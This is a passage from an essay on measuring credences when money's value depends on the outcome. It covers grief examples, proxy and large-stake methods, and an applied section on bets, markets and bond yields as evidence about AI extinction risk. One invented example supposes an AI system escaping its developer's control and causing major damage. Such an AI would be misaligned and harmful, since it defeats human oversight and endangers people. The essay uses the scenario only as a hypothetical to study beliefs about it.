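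If a placebo effect makes the trial unsuitable, the observer can choose another proxy, such as a gene linked to recovery that half of all men carry. Tsakas also explains how to build a proxy. The observer collects predictions from doctors, then puts a green ball in an urn for each doctor who predicts recovery and a red ball for each who does not. He adds meaningless balls, half of each colour, and draws a ball from the urn at random. If it is green, he tells the wife what share of the green balls come from doctors. He then asks how likely it is that the drawn ball came from a doctor, first supposing her husband recovers and then supposing he does not. She need only believe that the doctors' predictions contain some information. Tsakas suggests the same design for voters who want a particular candidate to win, with a poll in place of the doctors.

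Jay Lu's earlier method also adds a second source of uncertainty, but it uses many choices made after independent signals, as in loan approvals or hiring. Tsakas's method works better for events that happen only once.

His method needs stakes in every state, because it pays for each conditional credence only in the state concerned. The devastated husband has no reason to report honestly what he believes on the supposition that his wife dies. Suppose half of all patients carry a gene that makes her operation more dangerous, and his bets reveal a credence of 0.40 that she carries it, given that she survives. Let d be his credence in her death, and x his credence that she carries the gene, given that she dies. Then

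0.40 × (1 − d) + x × d = 0.50

If x is 0.60, d is 0.50, but the observer can't measure x. He knows only that x is at most 1, so d is at least 1/6.

Savage's method does not provide this lower bound. If the husband were certain that his wife would survive, his credence in the gene given her survival would equal his overall credence of 0.50. An observer who knows that the conditional credence is 0.40 can therefore conclude that he does not think her death impossible. This conclusion depends entirely on the husband accepting that the gene has a probability of one half. Tsakas assumes for simplicity that there are no null states, and explains in a footnote how to adapt the method by leaving them out. For this husband, leaving them out would mean treating his wife's survival as certain, which is inconsistent with his credences about the gene.

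### Very large stakes

Two proposals from 1999, one by Karni and one by Jean-Yves Jaffray and Karni, use ordinary bets but raise the stakes. As Tsakas describes them, both assume that utility in each state is bounded, and they approximate the true credence as the stakes grow without limit.

The farmer's credence in a drought is 0.20, and he will have $10,000 after a drought and $40,000 otherwise. His utility for wealth w is w / (|w| + 10,000), which always lies between −1 and 1. If the observer offers him bets in which he wins or loses $100, an extra dollar is worth about six times as much to him after a drought, and his revealed credence is 0.61. If he wins or loses $100,000 instead, his revealed credence is 0.20, because a win or loss that large takes him close to the top or bottom of his utility scale, and his original wealth hardly matters.

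The method requires utility to be bounded and the distance between its top and bottom to be the same in every state. For the downhearted husband, that distance would be halved if his wife died, so he would still reveal a credence of one third at any stakes. For the devastated husband, it would be zero, so no sum of money would help. Tsakas objects that the method requires either enormous payments or hypothetical ones, and notes that its inventors acknowledged this and saw no alternative at the time.

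Jaffray and Karni proposed a second method for people whose utility depends on the state only because of payments the observer does not know about, such as those from an insurance policy. The observer first measures those payments and then elicits beliefs in the usual way. This could work for the farmer but not for grief, which is not a sum of money that an observer can add to someone's wealth.

### Asking which event is more likely

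In *Optimal Statistical Decisions* (1970), the statistician Morris DeGroot started from judgements that one event is more likely than another, without deriving them from preferences. He assumed that a person can compare any event with the result of a uniform random draw, such as the spin of a wheel. Suppose Lena judges doom more likely than the wheel stopping in the first 24 per cent of its circumference, but less likely than it stopping in the first 26 per cent. Her credence in doom is then about 0.25.

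DeGroot's procedure resembles Savage's use of lottery tickets. Savage's method gave doom a probability of 0 because Lena had no reason to stake a prize on it. DeGroot's question involves no prize, so her answer does not depend on what she wants in any state.

The observer must instead assume that Lena understands the question, considers it carefully and answers honestly. He can check that her comparisons are consistent, for example that she does not judge doom more likely than "doom or stagnation". But someone who wanted to alarm him could give consistent answers that exaggerated the danger. He could not prevent this by paying her for accuracy, because she would again have no use for the payment if doom occurred.

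| Method | Added evidence | Key assumption | Does it give a credence in a state in which no prize matters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries over states and prizes | Preferences among lotteries that fix the chances of the states | Tastes within each state are the same in real and hypothetical preferences | No, but it shows that no prize matters there |
| Influence on the state | Choices by someone who can affect what happens | The value of a prize varies with the state but not with the act | Not by Baccelli's proof, but the prices of measures that prevent the state with known probabilities could reveal it |
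| Ranking of propositions | Which news the person would rather learn | She can rank any two propositions | A range, or a single value if desirability has no limits or bets supply a suitable ratio |
| Proxy | Credences about a related fact, given each state | She has no stake in the proxy once she knows the state, and her credence in it equals its known probability | At most a lower bound |
| Very large stakes | Bets for enormous sums | Utility has limits that are equally far apart in every state | No |
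| Direct comparison | Judgements about which event is more likely | She answers carefully and honestly | Yes |

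## Whether there is an absolute credence apart from choice

When Lena judges doom about as likely as the wheel stopping in its first quarter, an observer records a credence of 0.25. A sceptic could object that the observer has discovered nothing, because Lena would make the same bets if the number were 0.01 or 0.90. On one view of credence, a number that makes no difference to her choices is not a fact about her. Others think she has an opinion about doom however she bets, and that bets are a poor way to discover it.

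### Credence as a pattern in choices

De Finetti began his treatise on probability by declaring that probability does not exist. He meant that it exists only in people's minds, as Nau (2001) explains in *De Finetti was Right*. If a credence is just the betting rate by which de Finetti defined it, then the downhearted husband's credence in his wife's death is one third, and he has no separate, truer credence of one half.

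Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, describes an extreme version of this view, on which credences are theoretical posits that help explain behaviour, not mental states. He doubts that Ramsey or de Finetti held it. They may have thought that credences are real mental states that we should understand through behaviour.

Representation theorems gave the idea a more exact form. Cozic and Hill (2015), in *Representation theorems and the semantics of decision-theoretic concepts*, examine the claim that such theorems define the concepts of decision theory. If they do, Lena's credences are whatever probabilities a theorem derives from her preferences, and if the theorem doesn't fix a number, there is no further fact about what it is. A behaviourist can treat the division between belief and value as a convention, as we already treat the zero point of utility.

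Nau accepts that betting rates mix belief with the value of money, but argues that de Finetti was right anyway. In his view, there is no measure of belief free of any attitude to money, only de Finetti's previsions. Economists call these risk-neutral probabilities because they are the credences a person would have if she made the same bets and valued every dollar equally. Nau argues that they are enough for statistical inference and decision analysis.

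The example of the downhearted husband shows why this is plausible. His true odds on his wife's death are 1 to 1, but his bets imply odds of 1 to 2. Suppose a scan gives a result that is twice as likely if she is going to die as if she is not. His true odds rise to 2 to 1 and his revealed odds to 1 to 1. An observer who applied Bayes' rule to the revealed odds would predict his new bets exactly, without knowing how much grief had affected his original bets.

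Products of credence and utility can predict choices even where Savage's method finds no probabilities. Baccelli describes an ascetic husband who would give up worldly concerns if his wife died, and would then rather have less money than more. He would rather bet on an impossible event than on her death, so by Savage's definition he thinks her death less likely than an impossible event. But suppose his credence in her death is 1/3, and each dollar has a utility of −1 if she dies and 1 if she survives. The products are then −1/3 for her death and 2/3 for her survival, and these are enough to predict his bets.

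As an account of belief, however, this makes fear hard to explain. One man in the hospital waiting room is certain that his wife will live. Another thinks his wife has an even chance, but he would care about nothing if she died. The two might make the same bets, yet only the second is frightened. A behaviourist who finds no difference in belief between them must explain the fear some other way. He could count pacing and trembling as behaviour, but then he is no longer relying on choices.

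He also has to decide which choices count. Lena's prices for the two devices that would stop doom could reveal her credence in it. If only offers that someone could really make count, she would acquire a credence in doom on the day an engineer built the devices, even if the news didn't change her opinion of the danger. If imaginary offers also count, her credence depends on choices that nobody will ever observe.

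Interpretivists can appeal to more than choices. They hold that a person's beliefs and desires are those that the best overall interpretation would attribute to her, and that a good interpretation must both make sense of what she does and make her opinions reasonable given her evidence. The philosopher David Lewis thought that choices alone leave too many interpretations open. Baccelli suggests imagining that the husband is a surgeon who knows the procedure. If he has seen half of such patients die, it is more reasonable to interpret him as having a credence of one half that the operation will succeed, and as someone who would be devastated if it failed, than as being sure that it will succeed.

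The appeal to evidence works for surgeons because they have records of past operations. Lena has no record of past catastrophes like the one she is considering, and several credences may be about equally reasonable given what she knows. An interpretivist would then have to conclude there is no fact about which one she has. So the appeal to evidence helps least with unprecedented catastrophes, where bets are also least informative.

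### Credence as a state of mind

Realists about credence reject the inference from "her choices fit these numbers" to "these are her credences". Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that we can describe a cash machine as a tireless human bank clerk, but it isn't one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty, but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and knows how to put her there, but still prefers the action that keeps her safe. Applying a representation theorem to his preferences would still yield the credences he had before the blow.

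A behaviourist will reply that such a mind is impossible. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this assumes a link between belief and preference that the theorem does not establish. The woman with the taxi fares illustrates a similar point, and she has no head injury. Meacham and Weisberg note that the standard theorems treat each person's utilities as the same in every state, which is arguably false of people like us.

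Their main argument is psychological. Beliefs are connected with fear, anger, memory and perception as well as with preference, and these connections can interfere with one another. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. Many people would also drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. A theorist could still hold that they maximise expected utility by adding a special pleasure in bargains to their utilities. But if every impulse counts as part of what people want, nobody can fail to maximise expected utility, and advising anyone to do so is pointless.

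The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek similarly reject attempts to define degrees of belief through bets or preferences, and propose that decision theory take the concept as primitive. A theory can still explain what is good or bad about credences without mentioning choice. The philosopher James M. Joyce does this in terms of accuracy, meaning closeness to the truth. Suppose the husband has a credence of 0.5 in his wife's death and 0.7 in her survival. We can measure his inaccuracy by counting a truth as 1 and a falsehood as 0, then adding the squared differences between his credences and these values.

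| | Inaccuracy if she dies | Inaccuracy if she survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for death, 0.7 for survival | 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74 | 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 |
| 0.4 for death, 0.6 for survival | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |

The second pair of credences, which sums to 1, is closer to the truth whatever happens, so he has a reason to obey the laws of probability even if he never bets. If his wife dies, a credence of 0.5 in her death will have been more accurate than the 0 that Savage's method infers, however little he then cares about money. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, observes that Joyce does not connect these credences with action. Easwaran would like to start from the credences and derive norms for preference, reversing Savage's order.

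Realists have another reason to distrust bets, which applies even when money keeps its value. According to Rabinowicz and Eriksson, in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, whether someone would accept a bet depends on the credence she would have if offered it, which may differ from the unconditional credence she has now. If a hospital administrator offered the husband good odds on his wife's survival, the offer might well make him less confident that she would survive.

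Baccelli stipulates that the devastated husband has a credence of one half about the operation and then asks whether his bets would reveal it, so the example cannot prove to a behaviourist that such a credence exists. It is persuasive because we can easily imagine the man. It seems obvious that he has an opinion about the operation, and if a colleague asked, he could answer that the chances were even. A behaviourist has to say either that we are imagining him wrongly or that his opinion is something other than a credence.

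Realists have more trouble explaining what makes a person's credence 0.5 rather than some other number. Meacham and Weisberg admit that if we replace each credence p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2, the new numbers rank propositions in the same order. A credence of 0.5 becomes 0, and a credence of 0.75 becomes 2. The new numbers are not probabilities, but with a suitably altered decision rule they fit the same preferences. The philosopher Lyle Zynda concludes that only the order is real. Meacham and Weisberg reply that the sizes of the differences help to explain how people think. You would not hesitate between staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 and staking it on George W. Bush being an alien, but you might hesitate between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one.

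Zynda's view undermines absolute credences less than it may seem to. Lena considers doom less likely than the wheel stopping in its first half, while someone with a credence of 0.90 in doom considers doom more likely than that. These judgements rank events by likelihood, so if both people regard equal sections of the wheel as equally likely, Zynda can agree that they differ about doom.

Another explanation is that the number is part of what the person thinks. Lennertz defends the view that a credence is a thought about how strongly the evidence supports a proposition. The husband's credence would then be 0.5 because he thinks the evidence supports his wife's death to that degree, and the explanation would not involve money. A common objection concerns Amy, who learns from a reliable mathematician that her parcel has arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true. Her evidence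 must support the parcel's arrival to degree 0 or 1, but she can't tell which, and a credence of 0.5 seems reasonable. Lennertz replies that she can accept a probability of 0.5 as a guide to action without believing that it is correct. That may be right about Amy, but the account then relies on action, which it had seemed not to need.

### Evidence besides choices

Baccelli takes a position between these two. He wants to keep the connection between belief and action while adding preferences that are not choices. He argues that the standard method already relies on such preferences. Anyone who assumes that $50 has the same value for the husband whether his wife lives or dies is assuming that he is indifferent between "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and "$50 and the operation has failed", and no choice could express that indifference.

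Baccelli reports that Karni and Mongin question whether ordinary preferences are much better than the hypothetical ones some economists distrust. Savage's theorem, for example, requires a person to rank every assignment of prizes to infinitely many states, and an experimenter could offer her only a few of them. Baccelli's analysis still suggests a difference. A person could in principle face any one of Savage's choices, and she could face some hypothetical choices if her beliefs were different. But to choose between a lottery in which the operation is certain to succeed and one in which it is certain to fail, she would have to act on two conflicting sets of beliefs at once.

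An observer who must accept reports of such preferences might as well ask the husband what he believes. Baccelli answers that credences inferred from both kinds of preference are still partly grounded in choices, so the person is ready to act on them. This is a good reason to use Baccelli's method for the downhearted husband. But the method cannot provide a number for the devastated husband, whose real and hypothetical preferences both show only that he would want nothing.

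In his case, the additional evidence cannot consist of preferences. He might tell a colleague that the chances are even, or judge that his wife is as likely to die as a coin is to land heads. News of her death might grieve him but not astonish him. If a nurse mentioned that the surgeon had sent for more blood, he would probably become less hopeful. Each of these signs can mislead. He might reassure his children that all will be well, and fear can make a disaster seem more likely than he would judge it when calm. Together, the signs could still make it very hard to believe that his credence in her death was 0.01.

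These signs would not distinguish 0.45 from 0.50. Surprise and inference are coarse evidence, and people often give round numbers when asked for a probability. When the signs conflict, there is no agreed rule for weighing what a man says against how he behaves. The signs may therefore reveal only a range for the devastated husband's absolute credence, and perhaps he has no credence more precise than that range.

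A realist about credences can treat a person's choices, statements, surprises and inferences as evidence of a hidden state. A rival view is that having a credence consists in the whole pattern of these things. The two views disagree only about people who match in all these respects, because a realist could still suppose that their credences differ. It is hard to think of a practical decision that would depend on which view is right. It matters much more whether evidence other than choices counts at all.

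### Predicting an agent and consulting one

A bookmaker who wants to know which bets the husband will accept needs only the products of belief and value, but the wife needs his credence itself. Baccelli imagines that she might decide whether to have the operation based on his opinion as a surgeon. Suppose she would go ahead only if her chance of survival were above 0.60. His credence is 0.50, so if she trusts his judgement she should refuse. But his bets would make the operation look safer the more he would suffer from losing her. If she relied on them, she would infer a chance of about 0.67 from the downhearted husband and 1 from the devastated one, and she would agree to the operation in either case.

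She wants to combine his credence with her own values, so she needs his credence separately from his values. Asking which option he would choose for her would not give her that, because his choice would also depend on how he weighed the risk of losing her against years of caring for an invalid, and that comparison is hers to make.

An insurer may have to both measure credences and predict choices. For extreme risks such as epidemics, terrorist attacks and exceptional natural disasters, statistics are scarce, and Baccelli notes that insurers usually have to rely on expert opinion. To set a price that will cover its losses, the insurer needs the expert's credence, undistorted by how much the expert would value money after the disaster. It can forecast how many customers will buy at that price from their willingness to pay alone, without separating how much of it comes from belief and how much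 from need.

Economic theory also depends on separating credences from utilities, more than its practice of working from choices would suggest. Many results assume that several people start with the same credences, and some results about investment depend on what investors believe about returns. Baccelli argues that such results cannot be applied unless someone can identify people's beliefs. Ines and Vera would pay the same prices for election tickets, so an economist who used only the products of credence and utility would treat them as having the same opinion of the candidates.

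Predicting someone's choices can also require knowing the credence. If counselling doubled the value the downhearted husband would place on money as a widower, the product for his wife's death would also double, from 0.25 to 0.50, and an observer could forecast his new bets without separating belief from value. For the devastated husband, the product is 0, and doubling it would leave it at 0. If he came to care about money, an observer who knew only his old bets could not forecast his new ones. Likewise, an observer who knew only what Lena would pay for tickets on growth and stagnation could not forecast what she would pay for the devices that would stop doom.

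## Bets and market prices on AI catastrophe

Some researchers fear that an advanced AI system with the wrong goals could cause human extinction, and sceptics have challenged them to bet on it. An ordinary ticket wouldn't work if Lena's doom is extinction. Nobody would be alive to spend the winnings, so she would pay nothing for the ticket whatever her credence.

A catastrophe with survivors is different because money might still buy something. Suppose Lena gives a credence of 0.10 to an AI-run attack on power grids that would kill a tenth of the population. If she would need cash to buy food and leave the city, a dollar might be worth three times as much to her after the attack. Her bets would then reveal odds of 1 to 3 instead of her true odds of 1 to 9, and she would pay $25 for a ticket that pays $100 if the attack happens. If the banks would collapse and a dollar would be worth a tenth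 as much, she would pay about $1. Neither price matches her credence, but either one shows that she thinks the attack is possible. Both prices also assume that the seller could pay after the attack.

### Prepaid bets

In a prepaid bet on extinction, the optimist pays the pessimist now, while she can still enjoy the money, and she repays a larger sum later if the world survives. Let X be the payment now, Y the repayment after inflation, and T the number of years between them. Let r be the pessimist's real discount rate, which is the yearly return that would make her willing to wait for money if she were sure to survive. If money has linear value for her, she gains when

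X > (1 − p) × Y / (1 + r)^T

which rearranges to

p > 1 − (X / Y) × (1 + r)^T

Her acceptance therefore sets a lower bound on her credence in extinction, but only for an observer who knows r.

The best-known bet dates from January 2017, when the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that AI threatens human survival. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky expects to gain if his credence in such a catastrophe is above 0.50 at a discount rate of zero, above 0.27 at 3 per cent, and above 0.06 at 5 per cent. At 5.5 per cent, he breaks even with a credence of zero. Caplan noticed this and described the bet as mainly a bet on real interest rates staying below 5.5 per cent.

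Lena, whose credence is 0.25, would accept these terms if she discounted the future at 5 per cent and refuse them at 3 per cent. Two people can even take opposite sides of the bet when they have the same credence in extinction, say 0.30. If the one who receives the money discounts at 3 per cent, she gains at any credence above 0.27. If the one who pays could otherwise earn only 2 per cent, he gains at any credence below 0.35.

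The terms also determine which outcome p is a credence in. Under the agreement, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Yudkowsky would still owe Caplan money after a war that left a million survivors, though perhaps nobody would collect it. Caplan also wins if a person deliberately uses an AI to end the world, but he remarked that he could not collect his winnings after any kind of extinction. The bound therefore applies to Yudkowsky's credence that he will not have to pay, for whatever reason.

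A reader of Caplan's post described paying Yudkowsky $10 in a 2008 bet. Yudkowsky owes the reader $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a non-aligned superintelligence and the world is not destroyed. Leaving discounting aside, Yudkowsky expects to gain if his credence in that combination is below 0.01. His credence could be that low because he is nearly certain that such a system would kill everyone, or because he thinks nobody will ever build one. To infer his credence in extinction given superintelligence, an observer would also need to know how likely he thought it was to be built.

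Greg Colbourn, an investor who expects AI catastrophe soon, has since accepted two prepaid bets with much shorter terms. In 2024, another donor sent €10,000 on his behalf to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, he owes €20,000, adjusted for inflation. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that he had paid Colbourn $250. Colbourn owes him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. The table lists the 2026 bet as lasting four years, slightly longer than its actual term, and so understates the bound.

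| Pessimist's real discount rate | Yudkowsky, 2017 (13 years) | Colbourn, 2024 (3.7 years) | Colbourn, 2026 (4 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3% | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 10% | no bound | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Shorter bets depend less on the discount rate, so on paper Colbourn's acceptance says much more about his credence than Yudkowsky's does about his.

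### Loans, default and publicity

Commenting on the announcement of the 2017 bet, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since a mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 at a real rate of 3 per cent, he would owe $147 after 13 years instead of $200. The loan is better for him at any credence in doom below 1, so a pessimist who can borrow at such a rate should refuse the bet however likely she thinks doom is. An observer then learns nothing about her credence from her refusal, and her acceptance suggests that she wants something besides the money.

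Critics made the same point about Colbourn's 2024 bet. He replied that banks had refused him a mortgage because his income was irregular, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10 per cent a year, a rate that might rise. At 10 per cent, a €10,000 loan would grow to about €14,200 by the end of 2027, well below what he would owe on the bet.

Caplan thinks that pessimists who took their own view seriously would borrow massively to enjoy their final years, and he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. But a high credence in doom need not justify massive borrowing. Suppose a woman divides her wealth between two periods at zero interest, has logarithmic utility in each, and has a credence of p that she will die before the second. She should spend a share 1 / (2 − p) of her wealth in the first. That share is half if p is zero and two thirds if p is 0.50, because she still has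 an even chance of needing the rest. Lenders may also refuse an unsecured loan to someone who says she does not expect to repay it.

A prepaid bet has the same problem with default. If the optimist demands that the pessimist lock away the repayment, she receives $100 but loses the use of $200, which leaves her $100 less to spend before the world ends, if she is right that it will. A house would be better security because she could go on living in it. Colbourn considered this, but heard that a court would probably not enforce the contract. His opponent in 2024 relied on Colbourn's reputation instead. The opponent estimated that shares would otherwise earn 5 per cent a year after inflation, so the bet was worthwhile if he could expect to receive 60 per cent of the repayment. He expected about 90 per cent.

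A pessimist who thinks she might default can accept the bet with a lower credence in extinction. Suppose she accepts Caplan's 2026 terms, discounts at 5 per cent, and thinks that if the world survives there is a one in five chance she will not repay. Her acceptance then implies a credence in extinction of at least 0.24, rather than the 0.39 it would imply if she were certain she would repay.

Colbourn wrote that his main motive was to show publicly how seriously he took the danger. If the attention was worth $250 to him, he would gain from the 2026 bet even with a credence of zero in catastrophe. Larger sums would make publicity less important, but they would also make default more tempting and the assumption of linear value less plausible. In 2024, he also judged that $10,000 for PauseAI that year would do much more good than $19,000 at the end of 2027. Anyone who thinks early donations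 are at least twice as useful as late ones can accept such a bet without believing in doom at all.

Yudkowsky jokingly tried to exploit Caplan's winning streak by having him bet on the world's survival. Caplan's public betting record was perfect, while Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016. Yudkowsky added that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about the odds. We have good evidence that both men are worried about AI, but it comes mostly from what they say.

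Play-money markets such as Manifold avoid debts and lawsuits. Users trade for points, and a market on extinction by 2030 can pay out only to those who bet against it. A trader who wants points should therefore buy "no" at any price that gives her a better return than other markets, whatever her credence in extinction. If other markets would earn her 5 per cent a year for four years, she will pay up to 0.82 points for a "no" share that pays 1. A "yes" price of 0.18 could then persist even if every trader considered extinction impossible. Traders who buy "yes" might hope to sell later at a higher price or might want to register an opinion, and the price is a poll to the extent that they are registering opinions.

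### Reading extinction risk from interest rates

Like Caplan, the buyer of a government bond pays now and benefits later only if the world survives. If many people came to expect extinction, they would save less and borrow more, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract lenders. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use this reasoning to infer what markets expect from AI. They add that people who expected AI to make them much richer would also save less, because an extra dollar would be worth less to them later. Either expectation should raise long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

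Their argument starts from a standard condition for someone who is content with the amount she saves:

1 = β × s × E[u′(next year's consumption) / u′(this year's consumption)] × (1 + r)

Here β is the weight she gives next year's utility relative to this year's, s is the probability that she survives the year, and u′ is the value of an extra unit of consumption. E is the expected value, and r is now the market's real interest rate. If consumption stays constant, the ratio in brackets is 1. With β at 0.99, r is then about 1.0 per cent if survival is certain and about 3.1 per cent if the annual risk of extinction is 2 per cent.

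When consumption grows at a known rate, the condition becomes approximately

r = impatience + annual extinction risk + growth / σ

where σ measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. Chow and colleagues use 1 per cent for impatience and 1 for σ in a rough calibration. Growth of 1 per cent then gives a real rate of 2 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent, their benchmark for an economy transformed by AI, gives 31 per cent.

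Unlike a bet on catastrophe, an interest rate can depend on an absolute credence, because it compares money now with money later, which is useful only if the world survives. But the same rate is consistent with very different credences, as these invented cases show.

| Impatience | Annual extinction risk | Expected growth | Real interest rate | Chance of extinction within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
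| 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% | 26% |
| 1% | 2% | 0% | 3% | 45% |

An error of one percentage point in the estimate of impatience would change the inferred chance of extinction within 30 years from 0 to 26 per cent. A low real interest rate is more informative than a high one, because it suggests that investors expect neither rapid growth nor extinction. In the January 2023 forum post that became their paper, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

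Uncertainty about growth could hide the effect of extinction risk on interest rates, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge. People who are unsure how rich they will be save more as a precaution, which lowers the rate. If σ is 1 and growth has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their formula subtracts 2 points from the rate, enough to cancel the effect of a 2 per cent annual extinction risk. They also describe cases in which growth would not raise rates, for example if new products kept an extra dollar as valuable as before. In all the models they consider, however, a higher risk of death raises the rate. Their new evidence, from inflation-linked bonds and surveys of forecasters in 89 countries, concerns expected growth, not extinction.

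Critics doubt that a few well-informed investors could move the interest rate. Ordinarily, a trader who knows that a price is wrong can bet heavily against it and profit when others discover the mistake. A trader who foresees extinction profits only if others come to agree with her early enough for her to spend her winnings. Otherwise, she can only spend more of her own money now, which has no noticeable effect on the world's supply of savings. On this view, the rate mainly reflects the beliefs of ordinary savers, weighted by wealth, and could be low even if the few people who have studied the question are alarmed.

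Interest rates also depend on who benefits from growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that "economic growth" is not really one thing. The economist Caleb Maresca has since built a model in which AI automates most human labour and the gains go largely to people who hold risky assets. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the risk-free rate falls almost to zero. In an earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), competition for wealth before AI arrives raises interest rates without any risk of extinction. Low and high rates can therefore each have more than one explanation.

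Share prices are no easier to interpret. In the model in *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), investors buy AI stocks partly to insure themselves against an AI boom that would leave them worse off. The price is then higher than their credence in the boom would justify, for the same reason that a farmer might overpay for a ticket that pays out in a drought. Chen explains in a preface that AI agents wrote the rest of the paper, so it is best treated as an illustration of the mechanism.

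### How bond yields respond to new models

Changes in rates might be easier to interpret than their level, because impatience is unlikely to change in the weeks around a model release. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026) examines US government bond yields before and after 30 release dates for major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. If the releases had made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction, yields should have risen. Instead they fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

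The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Andrews and Farboodi found no significant change around the other 13. After they corrected for testing many maturities, the overall result remained significant with a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, at the 5 per cent level on one method and the 10 per cent level on another, but not with a window of 30 days.

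Andrews and Farboodi interpret the falls using a simple model in which one representative investor sets all prices. In this model, the average release would have lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or some mixture of the two. Extreme outcomes include extinction and an abundance so great that money no longer matters. If the falls came entirely from changes in this probability, it would have dropped by 2.93 points over the 30 releases, so it must have started at 2.93 per cent a year or more. A constant annual risk of 2.93 per cent implies a 59 per cent chance of an extreme outcome within 30 years. Bond investors are unlikely to have believed this in 2022, and Andrews and Farboodi consider the model's assumptions implausible.

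Andrews and Farboodi also test whether changes in the probability of extinction or abundance could alone explain the fall in yields. Take two bonds that pay on the same date. If investors' credence in extinction before that date falls from 0.25 to 0.20, each bond's value rises by a factor of 0.80 / 0.75, and the ratio of their prices stays the same. As in the cancellation argument, the ratio depends only on beliefs about cases where the money would still matter. Andrews and Farboodi compared ordinary Treasury bonds with inflation-protected ones and found that the ratio did change at longer maturities, though the evidence is only marginally significant at nine years and stronger beyond that. They conclude that changes in these probabilities cannot explain the whole fall.

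Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer an explanation that involves no pessimism about growth. Faster growth raises US tax revenue much more than spending, so good news about AI makes government debt safer. They estimate that an extra tenth of a percentage point of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt, and could lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points if markets took full account of it. Andrews and Farboodi reply that the price of insurance against a US government default should then have moved around the releases, but it mostly did not. They also discuss the possibility that AI pushes rates down by enriching wealthy households, which save more of their gains.

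Daniel Björkegren builds on the same method in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). Andrews and Farboodi report that he finds yields fall around releases of models that companies keep closed but rise around releases of models that anyone can download. None of the explanations above easily accounts for this difference. Economists are still debating what AI implies for interest rates, as are Federal Reserve policymakers (Christensen and Rudebusch 2026). The bond market seems to react to AI, but nobody has derived a credible probability of extinction from it.

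### Comparing early and late payments

Bets on warning signs can provide a bound that does not depend on the discount rate. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the warning event is that an AI system escapes its developer's control before the end of 2028 and causes $100 billion of damage. The catastrophe is extinction between 2029 and 2035, and p is Lena's credence in it. An observer offers her two comparisons:

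- A ticket that pays $100 at the end of 2028 if the warning event has happened is worth as much to her as a certain $50 on that date.
- A ticket that pays $100 at the end of 2035 if the warning event happened by 2028 is worth as much to her as $40 in 2035.

Everyone is alive to collect the early payments, so the first comparison gives her absolute credence in the warning event, 0.5. Both late payments are worthless if humanity dies out. The second comparison therefore gives her credence in the warning event conditional on survival, 0.4. Let x be her credence in the warning event given extinction. Then

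0.5 = 0.4 × (1 − p) + x × p

Since x is at most 1, p must be at least 0.1 / 0.6, or 1/6. The arithmetic is the same as for the devastated husband and the gene, but here an early bet measures the corresponding credence, whereas the observer had to assume that the husband accepted a known probability of one half.

The bound is exact if Lena is certain that the warning event would precede extinction. Otherwise p depends on x, and is 0.25 if x is 0.8 and 0.50 if x is 0.6. Lena's bets can't reveal x, because she could never collect on a bet that pays only if extinction occurs. A bet on an event that she thinks is unrelated to extinction would have the same price early and late, so it would give a lower bound of zero even if she thought extinction nearly certain.

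Events that make survival more likely can also be used to set a lower bound on someone's credence in extinction. Suppose Lena gives a credence of 0.20 to an international halt to AI development before 2029. She thinks humanity has a 0.90 chance of surviving until the end of 2035 with the halt and 0.30 without it. The early ticket on the halt is worth $20 to her. Her credence is 0.18 that there is a halt and humanity survives, and 0.42 that humanity survives at all, so the late ticket is worth 0.18 / 0.42 of a certain late payment, or about $43. When the late price is above the early one, her credence in extinction must be at least 1 minus the early price divided by the late price, here 0.53. Her actual credence is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.58.

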